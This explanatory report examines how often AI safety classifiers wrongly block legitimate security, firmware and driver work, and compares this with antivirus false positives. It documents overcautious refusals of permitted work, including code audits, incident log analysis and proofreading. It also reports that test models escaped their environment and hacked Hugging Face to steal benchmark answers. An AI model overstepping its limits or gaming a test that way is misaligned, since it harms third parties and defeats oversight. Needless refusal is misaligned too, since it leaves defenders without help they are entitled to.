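When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper bound on the total disruption but is not a false-positive rate.

False-positive rates are also measured per request, whereas Anthropic counted sessions, which may contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 5% of sessions would have at least one intervention.

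Anthropic's figure also covers all topics. Most people who use a general model never ask about anything close to an attack, so their sessions lower the average. Biology questions, which have their own classifiers, raise it. Driver developers make up a tiny share of sessions, so the figure is compatible with almost any error rate for them.

Outside testers saw a somewhat higher rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The index's ten tests are meant to measure ability, not to cause harm, so most of these fallbacks were probably unnecessary. But its mix of tasks differs from what users ask, and this rate also combines all subjects.

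For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported a reduction in interventions but not how often they occur. Claude Code users should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5's safeguards, according to iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) limits that figure to "some users" and reports an 85% reduction for medical and biological questions.

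Depending on the starting rate, a 60% reduction could be a fall from 10% of sessions to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%. Part of the reduction also comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards often blocked. Suppose 40% of interventions under the old rules had stopped such searches. Allowing them would reduce interventions by 40% even if the classifier became no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

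Anthropic also says the classifier became more accurate, with fewer false positives in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5 at launch. It defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. The policy change also helps users, since a security team can now search its own code, but the 60% figure does not separate this benefit from the improvement in accuracy.

The same difficulty applies to Claude Opus 5. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions for Opus 5 than for Fable 5. Opus 5 was also newly allowed to search source code. OpenAI expected its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex to affect a small portion of traffic but gave no figure.

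### How an average can improve without helping those most affected

Even a true false-positive rate could be much lower than the rate for low-level engineers, as in the earlier invented example. It could also fall without any benefit to them. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 30% of harmless requests from 1% of users and 0.5% of those from everyone else. If everyone sends the same number of harmless requests, the average is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or about 0.8%. The table also shows what would happen in sessions of ten harmless requests, assuming blocks are independent.

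| Users | Harmless requests blocked | Sessions with at least one wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| Most affected 1% | 30% | 97% |
| Other 99% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Average | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In this example, 1% of the users receive about 38% of the wrong blocks. Almost none of them can finish a session without one.

Improvements can be just as uneven, and a company that judges its progress by the average may prefer a change that does nothing for the most affected group. It could cut the average by 60%, to about 0.32%, by almost eliminating mistakes for the other 99%. Reducing the most affected group's rate from 30% to 0.5% instead would cut the average by only 37%.

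The example is invented, and a company may have no such group among its users. Only separate results for particular kinds of work can show whether it does.

### Tests with harmless tasks

One test in Anthropic's system cards comes closer to measuring a false-positive rate for security work. The company sampled cyber-related sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how often the classifiers of newer models would block them. The defensive sessions included secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. It attributes the remaining blocks partly to the wider safety margin it chose for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber abilities.

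This test uses real sessions and includes the classifiers, so it is more informative than the share of all sessions with an intervention. But it leaves out any session that the language model did not label purely defensive. The model and the classifiers might both misclassify a request to intercept kernel calls for a new monitoring tool, and the test would not count that error. Rare kinds of work are also as rare in the sample as they are among Anthropic's users.

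The system cards also report refusal rates for benign requests on sensitive subjects, which are easier to misread. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of these requests through the API and 0.34% in Anthropic's own app. Anthropic had earlier reported 0.09% and 0.47% for Opus 5. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, but most have nothing to do with software, and Anthropic ran the tests without its production classifiers. Fable 5.1 could therefore repeatedly block a developer's harmless requests despite the 0% result.

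Public benchmarks also mostly test models without these classifiers. CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests Meta released in 2024, introduced a "false refusal rate", which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble requests for help with an attack. *PurpCode* (2025) used 750 prompts from that series to test a model trained to write secure code, and added 589 shorter prompts under the name XSCode. The researchers generated about 5,000 candidates from terms in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, filtered them automatically, and had six graduate students choose the final set by hand. The 32-billion-parameter PurpCode model answered over 90% of the prompts appropriately, and refused harmless ones less often than OpenAI's o4-mini or the Qwen3 models. XSCode is useful for finding models that refuse simple coding requests because they contain alarming terms, but its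 short prompts are very different from a week's work on firmware.

Written security rules in a coding agent's instructions rarely stop ordinary programming work. *SkillShield* (2026) tested such rules by giving six language models 731 harmless tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. With each of five existing defences, no model refused any task on safety grounds. With SkillShield's more specific rules, the models refused between 0.11% and 0.14% of tasks on average.

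The same experiment suggests that broad rules cause more false positives than specific ones. SkillShield's specific rules usually describe command patterns that do not appear in harmless tasks. Another version uses broader principles, which the researchers derived from records of earlier failures. In its worst configuration, this version led the Qwen3 model to refuse 16.3% of the harmless tasks, compared with 0.27% under the specific rules. The researchers explain that ordinary tasks can show the same broad signals. Across all six models, the average refusal rate for that type of configuration was only 1.49%, which hid the much higher rate for Qwen3.

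Low-level engineering probably shares more of these broad signals than ordinary programming does, but none of these tests gives a separate rate for drivers, firmware, hypervisors or debuggers. The closest category is the competition study's malware analysis, which includes reverse engineering. The study's other categories cover network defence, such as firewalls, passwords and logs.

A few examples would not fill this gap. If a classifier blocked none of 30 harmless driver tasks, its true error rate for such work could still be close to 10%. It would have to allow about 300 in a row to provide good evidence that the rate was below 1%. The tasks would also need to vary, because testing it on 300 versions of the same printer driver would reveal little about how it handles work on a new hypervisor.

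## What happens to engineers and responders who are wrongly blocked?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to part of its production systems by an autonomous AI agent. AI safeguards stopped the company from using the models it had first chosen for the investigation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, is a first-hand account of the attack and the block.

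### The blocked investigation at Hugging Face

The intrusion began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software and ran code on one of its machines. The agent then took wider control of that machine, stole credentials for cloud services and internal clusters, and spread to several clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion.

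The responders, who investigate and contain break-ins, then had to work out what the agent had done. Their log of its actions held more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI agents to read the whole log, reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

Hugging Face's incident responders first tried leading models through commercial APIs. The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's command-and-control servers, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face, these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The log recorded a real attack, and nothing in it proved that the victim was sending it.

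The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says that analysing the log with AI took hours instead of the usual days. It says another benefit was that no attacker data, including the credentials in it, left its systems. That can only be true of the work with GLM-5.2, because a provider has to receive a request before its safeguards can block it.

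Hugging Face doesn't say how long the responders spent on the commercial models, and it reports no extra damage from the block. The known effects are some failed attempts and a change of tools during the incident. By the company's own comparison, responders with no other model might have lost days. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch, since open models are its business and it had the hardware to run one. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether smaller companies could do the same.

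The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it sent its feedback to the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and test a capable model for their own machines before an incident.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents turn known flaws into working exploits. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left out the classifiers it uses in production. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. By the time OpenAI made contact, Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open models. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its access programme for security work.

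The responders also had trouble telling harmless code from attack tools. Rob T. Lee, writing for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes a post-mortem that he co-wrote and Hugging Face's team reviewed. Although the team were specialists with full access to the machines, they could not tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, so they treated the doubtful code as dangerous and rebuilt about a third of their infrastructure from clean copies.

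### What later accounts added

Journalists and security companies soon retold the case, often adding details that are not in the disclosure. Open Source For You (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 among the models that declined the work, but Hugging Face named no model or provider. The programmer Simon Willison also suspects Anthropic and OpenAI, but he makes clear in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that this is a guess. The Stack calls the models American but notes that Hugging Face did not identify them.

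Outsiders can't check the block against the provider's policy without knowing who the provider was. Anthropic lists log analysis and malware reverse engineering as benign, so if its classifiers blocked the responders, the block was either an error or part of the safety margin. Another provider may have had a rule against such requests.

Several accounts also overstate GLM-5.2's role. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, writes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack and understand its scope, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credits the model with detection too. The headline of TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* goes further and has the model "contain" the attacker. According to the disclosure, the monitoring system had flagged the intrusion before anyone tried to analyse the full log. Hugging Face does not name the model behind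 that system, and it credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis.

Cisco Talos adds that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response. Some delay is likely, since the responders first tried other models without success, but Hugging Face does not report one.

These details matter because politicians and investors took up the case. Forlini reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited it as proof that the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Sacks also argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. The disclosure supports him on one point, that safeguards blocked forensic work, but it contains no evidence that the attacker did more harm as a result.

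### The complaints about Fable 5

Security specialists had been complaining about similar blocks since Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, had warned that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). She expected some legitimate scientific and security work to fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, but less often with further testing.

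Lee, then chief of research at the SANS Institute, told the security magazine CSO that Fable 5's safeguards had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team complained that the safeguards had blocked a request to read a blog post, and the security researcher Matt Suiche had the same complaint about a request to write secure code. Suiche still thought some over-blocking was understandable at such an early stage.

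People who work on smart contracts had similar trouble. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and often controls money, so its owners have auditors check it for flaws. Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected their complaints the day after the launch. Joseph Delong, who runs the payments company Colossus Pay, said Fable 5 refused to audit a contract or even look at his code. Banteg, a developer at the blockchain project Yearn, said the safeguards stopped every security-related prompt. Zeng Jiajun, who founded a tool for recovering lost wallets, found the model too sensitive even for ordinary Ethereum app development.

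These complaints probably include both mistaken and intended blocks. Suiche's and Zeng's work, and much of Lee's, was of kinds that Anthropic lists as benign, so its policy did not call for blocking it. Anthropic probably did intend to block many of the audits, under the rule on searching for vulnerabilities that it relaxed in September.

Maintainers of open-source software ran into the same rule when they checked their own code. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng (2026), the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, describes asking two coding agents for a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office tasks that he had just released. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to switch to a less capable model. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible lines of attack, then refused to continue. His team finished the review with two Chinese open-weight models,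 Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

Ng writes that he can't think of any security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. Attackers can also download OpenWorker and ask for the same scan, so any benefit would have to come from stopping them. In October 2026, Anthropic told users that they don't need special access to review code, patch known issues or triage security alerts with its generally available models. More advanced work, such as validating exploits, may require special access.

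Willison, who maintains the open-source data tool Datasette, reports that Fable 5 would not proofread his article about the Hugging Face incident and insisted on switching him to a weaker model. This block is harder to defend, because the article describes an attack in general terms and contains nothing that would help anyone repeat it. The harm was small, since a weaker model can proofread, but the case suggests that the subject of a text can be enough to trigger a fallback.

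### Low-level work in the issue trackers

Users of Claude Code and Codex report faults in public issue trackers on GitHub, and some of these reports concern work close to the hardware. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) lists several from before the launch of Fable 5. Issue 64405 is about engineers' work on embedded devices, including writing firmware to boards and setting eFuses. An eFuse is a fuse in a chip that a manufacturer can burn only once, to store a key or setting permanently. Manufacturers often use eFuses to make a device accept only approved firmware, so blocking this work can delay a security measure.

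Other users on yurukusa's list were doing routine server audits (issue 61185) or hardening their own software (issue 63751). In the server case, the agent had printed a 17,000-line blocklist, and yurukusa thinks this output alone may have triggered the block. That would fit Anthropic's statement that its checks cover files as well as what the user types.

Vaughan's *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* lists 2026 reports about Codex that include system administration, local code maintenance and network defence. According to the title of issue 23381, from 19 May, warnings "still block normal Gov/GSM dev work". GSM may refer to the mobile-network standard, but the title does not explain the abbreviation. Neither list includes a kernel or driver case. The reports about C, C++ and Rust that it-daily passed on suggest that such cases occur, but they don't identify a specific project to examine.

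yurukusa and Vaughan both have reasons to write about these problems. yurukusa sells a monthly digest on Claude Code's safety features, and Vaughan writes guides to Codex. The underlying reports come from the people who were blocked. A reader usually sees a short description and perhaps a screenshot, not the whole conversation, and so cannot rule out that an earlier request in it was against the rules.

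OpenAI confirmed one error. On 9 July it released a version of Codex with new instructions for Guardian, the component that reviews the agent's actions. According to Vaughan, Guardian then began treating ordinary code uploads to users' own private repositories as data theft. Four days later OpenAI restored the old instructions and described the problem in its release notes as a "prompting regression". The episode shows that a change in a reviewer's instructions can quickly produce false positives on everyday work, although Guardian is not the classifier that looks for cyber misuse.

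One clear case of a blocked firmware engineer is enough to show that the safeguards can mistake flashing a board for an attack. But reports like these cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many engineers flashed their boards without trouble, or how many were blocked and never reported it.

A rise in complaints does not by itself show that the error rate has risen. The technology site The Register counted two or three complaints a month about Claude Code in mid-2025 and more than 30 in April 2026, according to yurukusa. SC Media reports that users blame a stricter classifier in Claude Opus 4.7. But if ten times as many people were using Claude Code, the same error rate would also produce ten times as many complaints. Publicity may also have encouraged people to report blocks they would once have ignored.

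Cursor makes a code editor that gives programmers access to several companies' models, so it sees more requests than any one user does. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on Cursor's behalf said that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than Opus 4.6 and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. This makes a stricter classifier a likelier explanation for the rise, although Cursor gave no figures either.

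### What a block costs

The harm from lost time depends on what the user is doing. A programmer who has to look up an answer loses a few minutes. Cisco Talos points out that in a live incident, each refusal makes the analyst go back to working by hand while the attacker continues the attack.

A fallback saves some of that time, but its value depends on how much weaker the fallback model is. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, a recent model that many security specialists were already using, so they lost only the improvement they had hoped for. Protos reports that Taylor Monahan, a specialist in cryptocurrency security, similarly told her followers that Fable 5 "changes nothing for your average security person". A flagged Codex user could drop further, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-5.2. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex shows a notice of the switch, so an attentive user knows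 why the answers have become worse.

Blocks do more damage to agents that work on one task for hours. At each step, an agent's software normally resends the earlier conversation to the model, including anything that has triggered a classifier. yurukusa describes sessions in which, after a first block, the safeguards stopped even a harmless message like "ok". Users had to start over, losing the context the agent had built up and paying for the tokens to rebuild it. yurukusa infers the cause from users' reports, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

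Even without such stuck sessions, the average number of steps needed to finish a task grows faster than the task's length. Suppose that an agent must complete *n* steps in a row, that each step has an independent chance *p* of being wrongly blocked, and that every block forces the agent to start again. The agent will take an average of ((1 − *p*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1) / *p* steps to finish. The table uses an invented value of one in a thousand for *p*.

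| Steps in the task | Chance of finishing without a block | Average steps needed, with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 105 |
| 500 | 61% | 649 |
| 2,000 | 14% | about 6,400 |

The 2,000-step task is 20 times as long as the 100-step one but takes about 61 times as much work. Real agents usually lose less, because the files they have already changed survive a block. The example still shows why an error rate that a person asking single questions would hardly notice can make an agent unreliable for a week of firmware development.

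A change in safeguards can also interrupt a project partway through. In April 2026, the security researcher Tim Becker tried to resume several exploit-development sessions in Claude Code and got the same error each time, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Users said such tasks had worked days before. Anthropic later listed exploit development as high-risk, so these blocks may well have been intended.

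Account restrictions can also affect work unrelated to security. Vaughan writes that after repeated flags, OpenAI may send all of a Codex user's requests to the weaker model until the user verifies their identity and work or the restriction ends. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that responders can't risk having their account flagged during an incident. Neither he nor the disclosure said that this had happened to Hugging Face.

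Users often have difficulty identifying why they were restricted. In *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow* (2026), a developer who used Codex at home while connected to an office computer suspected that this had led to action against the account. OpenAI's systems may have flagged the account as possibly shared or stolen, which would have nothing to do with the content of the requests. Without knowing the cause, the developer could not know what to change or what to argue in an appeal.

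Some blocked users switch to other models, as Hugging Face and Ng's team did. The loss in quality can be small. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, the model that Fable 5 would have sent a blocked request to anyway. Delangue and Ng promote open models, so they have an interest in telling these stories, but their teams completed the work.

Lee advises security managers to test an open-weight model before they need one, rather than count on an exception process as a fallback. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends also testing any commercial model in advance on real attack material, since a model that handles a tidy exercise may block the logs of an actual intrusion. Both precautions take money and skilled staff. Hugging Face and Ng's team could switch quickly because they already worked with open models.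 A hospital's security staff might first have to find suitable hardware, install a model and learn to use it while an intruder was still on the network.

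## Why does antivirus software flag harmless programs, and what has reduced it?

Antivirus companies have dealt with false positives for decades. Their scanners have to classify a file as safe or unsafe within moments, and unusual programs are the hardest to classify. Low-level tools are especially prone to false positives because they share techniques with malware and have few users. The industry has tried several remedies, and testers have measured some of the results.

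### How a scanner judges a file

Most scanners combine four methods. The oldest checks a file for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues write in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020) that signatures recognise new versions of known malware with few errors but can't keep up with the volume of new files. VirusTotal, a website that checks files with dozens of scanners, was then analysing more than 680,000 new samples a day. A signature causes a false positive when its pattern also occurs in harmless software, for instance because the malware and the harmless program use the same library.

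Such an error is hard to miss when it affects a common file. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, as a virus. Windows XP computers in businesses, hospitals and schools restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections, and McAfee withdrew the update within hours. The response is slower when a scanner deletes a rarely used program, such as a firmware tool with eighty users.

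Scanners also apply heuristics, or rules about suspicious traits. Jitbit, a small software company, complains that some scanners detect a "trojan downloader" in programs that use ClickOnce, Microsoft's system for installing and updating Windows programs. A trojan downloader is malware that fetches more malware. An updater also fetches code from the internet and runs it, so a rule that looks for this behaviour can flag an updater with a harmless purpose.

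With machine learning, the company trains a classifier on large collections of harmless and malicious files instead of writing the rules by hand. The classifier uses whatever features separate the two collections, and those features may have little to do with harm.

A file's reputation depends on how many people have it, how long it has been around and who published it. Publishers can support their claim to a file with code signing. A certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate, which the publisher uses to sign the file. The signature becomes invalid if anyone alters the file. A new program from an unknown author has no users and often no signature, so its reputation is poor before anyone has examined what it does.

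Newness is still a reasonable warning sign. GNU's *Does Emacs contain a virus?*, the official answer for users of the text editor, advises extra caution about a release from the last few days. Suppose one in ten newly seen files is malicious, compared with one in 10,000 widely used files. A new file would then be 1,000 times as likely to be malicious, but a scanner that blocked every new file would be wrong nine times out of ten.

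Some false alarms occur because a scanner fails to finish examining a file. According to GNU, past alarms about Emacs seem to have come from scanners that hit a size limit while unpacking its archive and reported the failure as an "unknown virus".

### When packing looks like malware

Aghakhani and colleagues studied how packing, which both software companies and malware authors use, affects machine-learning classifiers. In one security company's data, about 75% of malicious files were packed, but so were up to 50% of harmless ones. An earlier study of 3 million downloads found an even smaller difference, with 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones packed. Knowing that a file is packed therefore multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 1.5 in the first dataset and by only 1.07 in the second.

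The researchers began with Windows programs in circulation in 2017. They kept only files that three sources agreed were harmless or malicious, which left 4,396 unpacked harmless programs, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 33,681 packed malicious ones. They then ran all of these through nine existing packers and one of their own, which produced another 341,444 files. For each of these new files, they knew both what the program did and which packer had processed it.

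The study extracted up to 56,543 features from each file, such as headers, text strings and short byte sequences, which a scanner can read without running the program. Its reported results come from a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

In the first experiment, all the harmless training files were unpacked and all the malicious ones were packed. The classifier partly learned to detect packing, so it flagged 23.40% of new harmless programs that were packed, compared with 2.64% of those that were unpacked.

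In another experiment, the researchers trained the classifier on harmless programs from four packers and malicious programs from the other five, then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Across all the ways of dividing up the packers, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The classifier had learned to label programs almost entirely by their packer rather than by what was packed inside.

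Adding packed harmless programs to the training data greatly reduced false positives on packed programs. With none in the training set, the classifier flagged 99.76% of the harmless programs that the researchers had packed. When all the harmless training programs were packed, it flagged 16.03%. But in a similar experiment with the programs from 2017, the same change raised false positives on unpacked programs from 3.18% to 16.24%, so a training set needs both packed and unpacked harmless programs.

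When the researchers left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, the improvement did not always hold.

| Packer missing from training | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Petite | 5.16% |
| MPRESS | 5.43% |
| Themida | 6.21% |
| PELock | 7.30% |
| UPX | 11.21% |
| Obsidium | 17.42% |
| tElock | 43.65% |
| PECompact | 47.49% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% |

Most packers preserve a program's version information, and the classifier relied on it. The packer kkrunchy removes this information, which helps explain the very high error rate. A developer using an unfamiliar packer could be almost unaffected or find most of their programs blocked, and could not predict which.

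In February 2019 the researchers also tested six commercial scanning engines through VirusTotal. All six used machine learning on features of this kind, according to their makers or VirusTotal. For each packer, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless ones.

For every existing packer, each engine flagged malicious and harmless programs at rates within two percentage points of each other. One engine, for example, flagged 81.5% of the harmless programs packed with PELock and 81.7% of the malicious ones. An alarm from these engines about a packed file was therefore almost useless for judging whether the file was malicious.

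This is close to a worst case. The researchers had just made the packed copies, so no user had them and they had no reputation. Antivirus software on a user's computer can also watch what a program does when it runs, and engines may have improved since 2019. However, the researchers had excluded 4,113 files whose status was disputed, and those were probably among the hardest to classify.

Later research found that packing had a smaller effect on accuracy. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports a weaker link between packing and misclassification than one might expect. One explanation is that common packers leave parts of a file untouched, and a classifier can still use those parts. This agrees with the better results Aghakhani and colleagues got after adding packed harmless programs to the training data.

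The features a classifier relies on may still be a poor guide to harm. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) examined how these features changed with the mix of packed and unpacked files. Even when all the files were packed, the most influential features were traces of certificates and text strings, which occurred mainly in harmless files. The program's instructions and the system functions it called mattered much less. Such a classifier can score well on a test and still wrongly flag a hobbyist's harmless program because it has no certificate.

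False positives can also carry over into new classifiers. Researchers often label training files using VirusTotal results, so a harmless packed program that several scanners flag gets labeled as malware. A classifier trained on that file learns the same mistake, and researchers may then use its detections to label the next training set. If antivirus vendors also copy one another's detections, agreement among their scanners is weaker evidence than it appears.

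### Unfamiliar compilers and tools

A program can be unusual simply because of the language it is written in. Go, a Google programming language that runs much of the internet's server software, is widely used, but scanners have flagged both its own tools and the programs people compile with it. Rob Pike, one of Go's creators, calls this "a common occurrence" in *doc/faq*, and added a question about it to the project's official FAQ. According to the FAQ's answer, quoted by ajstarks (2019) in *Helping to fixing Windows virus scanner false positives*, such an alarm is almost always a false positive, caused by the structure of Go programs, which scanners encounter less often than the output of other compilers.

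On ajstarks's own computer, Symantec's scanner flagged the files for their "reputation" rather than their structure, with separate messages for the main Go command, the compiler, the assembler and the linker. Better knowledge of Go's file structure would not have prevented those alarms. Reputation is an awkward test for programmers in general, because each time they compile a program they create a file that nobody else has.

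Google's backing of Go evidently did not solve the problem. In *Golang and virustotal* (Paolo C., 2022), a user reported that scanners were flagging the Go download and worried that this would put people off the language. A member of the project replied that this happens with every new release and that the project can do very little about it. Another developer told the project that using Go made no commercial sense if Windows was likely to flag the finished product on a paying customer's computer.

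A similar example comes from Rust, a newer language that programmers often use for low-level work. *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025), by the independent antivirus testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, lists a "Rustfmt package" among the harmless files that products flagged. Rustfmt is the name of the standard tool for formatting Rust code. At least ten products flagged the package, using engines from Bitdefender, Avast and Avira. Avast's name for it began with "FileRep", which suggests a reputation check, while Avira's began with "HEUR", presumably for a heuristic.

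One flagged Rust tool does not show that Rust caused the alarm. A good test would compare how often antivirus software flags the same harmless program written in C, Go, Rust and a rarer language such as Nim. The files would need equal reputations, because the effects of a rare language and a rare file would otherwise be hard to tell apart.

These lists also include tools for hardware work. In March 2026, four products flagged a "Pioasm package". Pioasm is the name of Raspberry Pi's assembler for the programmable input and output circuits on its small Pico boards, a tool few people outside electronics would need.

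### The WinRing0 dispute

It isn't always clear whether an alarm is a mistake. In 2025, Microsoft's Defender antivirus began flagging WinRing0, an open-source driver that gives ordinary programs access to a computer's hardware. Many tools used it to read temperatures, control fans or change the colour of a keyboard's lights.

OSNews' *WinRing0* quotes Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, whose computer fans ran out of control after Defender broke the app that managed them. The app's developer, Rémi Mercier, told Hollister that all independent and open-source hardware-monitoring software was "screwed". TechSpot's headline, *Windows Defender misidentifies key driver*, described the alarm as an error.

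Microsoft disagrees, writing on its support page for the alert that "This detection is valid" because WinRing0 has a flaw, publicly known since 2020 as CVE-2020-14979. The page lists a dozen affected tools, from volunteer projects such as Libre Hardware Monitor to the hardware maker MSI's Afterburner. Users can exempt the driver from scanning, but Microsoft recommends against it.

A driver with a known flaw can endanger a computer even if the driver's developers meant no harm and the owner installed it only to control a fan. Microsoft (2021) explained that attackers increasingly exploit flaws in legitimate drivers to gain control of the kernel, and sometimes then disable antivirus software.

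The users' complaint is also partly justified. Defender had to break working software to protect them from a possible attack, and the software's maintainers could not easily supply a replacement because Windows requires drivers to be signed. According to OSNews, the old version of WinRing0 was signed but had a flaw, and getting a corrected version signed was expensive. iBuyPower, which sells ready-made gaming PCs, planned to pay for an updated, signed version and share it with other developers.

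Whether this was a false positive depends on the label. WinRing0 is not malware, so labeling it as malware would be wrong, but Microsoft's original label, "VulnerableDriver", is accurate. In September 2025, some users reported that Defender had begun labeling a driver file from Open Hardware Monitor as a Trojan, a program that pretends to be harmless. If that was the same driver, the new label was wrong about its purpose, even if blocking it was justified.

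### How often scanners are wrong

AV-Comparatives regularly tests antivirus products on harmless files as well as malware. In its March *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the 20 products raised an average of 14 false alarms each, ranging from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. The table compares some of the products' results with those from the previous round, in September 2025, and gives the number of malware samples that infected the test computer in March.

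| Product | False alarms, September 2025 | False alarms, March 2026 | Malware missed in March, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 27 | 3 | 7 |
| Trend Micro | 6 | 8 | 91 |
| McAfee | 46 | 14 | 3 |
| F-Secure | 45 | 19 | 2 |
| K7 | 8 | 24 | 41 |
| Panda | 85 | 54 | 83 |

Products that raised more false alarms did not generally protect better. Eleven products raised ten or fewer false alarms, and all but one of them missed fewer than ten malware samples. Panda did badly on both measures. The products differed mostly in how well they tell malware from harmless files, rather than in where they set their thresholds.

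For the 18 products in both rounds, total false alarms fell 38%, from 391 to 242. Twelve products had fewer and six had more. Different test files may explain some of the fall, so it doesn't prove that the scanners improved. AV-Comparatives considers the comparison between products more meaningful than the absolute number. It doesn't give the size of its clean set, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate.

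The names of the alarms suggest that signatures cause few of them. In September, 25 of the 27 names from Microsoft ended in "ml", apparently for machine learning, and 40 of the 45 from Avira began with "HEUR", apparently for heuristics. Companies need these methods to catch new malware, but unlike signatures, they rely on guesswork to classify new software.

False positives are correlated across antivirus products. In March, 15 of the 20 products flagged the same "Thinkgrinder package". Some of this overlap occurs because several products license the same engine. For example, G Data, Total Defense and VIPRE all use Bitdefender's. AV-Comparatives also sees vendors increasingly assuming that a file must be malware because other scanners flag it.

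Most false alarms probably involve files that few people have. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) rates each flagged file on a five-level scale by its estimated number of users. AV-Comparatives expects most false alarms to fall into the lowest two levels, fewer than a hundred users and several hundred, but it doesn't report what share of them do.

Alarms about popular files are rare because vendors have usually approved such files in advance, or they notice the mistake and fix it quickly. If one in a thousand affected users reports a false alarm, a program with a million users will produce about 1,000 reports, while one with eighty users will probably produce none. Some vendors argue that an alarm is not a false positive if no user has complained. AV-Comparatives rejects this argument, partly because a rule that wrongly flags a rare file may later flag a common one.

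The test probably misses some of the errors that matter most to people who write unusual software. AV-Comparatives removes old files that no longer have users, and it does not count alarms about "highly questionable tools", such as programs that generate licence keys. A security tool with both honest and criminal users may be hard to classify under that rule.

### What small developers pay

Nir Sofer has published free Windows utilities under the name NirSoft since 2001. By May 2009 he was publicly complaining about how antivirus companies treat small developers. In a forum thread from that month, *Nir Sofer*, majoMo (2009) thanked him for doing so, and other users agreed.

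The problem was still there six years later. The forum post *Antivirus list of shame* (escalibur, 2015) quotes Sofer describing a program he wrote to download VirusTotal's results for every NirSoft tool and rank antivirus companies by their false positives. Softpedia's *A flawed methodology, but interesting results nevertheless* (2015) pointed out that NirSoft makes many password-recovery tools, which are useful to both honest users and criminals. A company may flag such a tool on purpose, to warn that someone could have installed it without the owner's permission. Sofer's ranking counted these warnings as false positives, but they are mistakes only if the company meant to flag malicious programs rather than risky ones.

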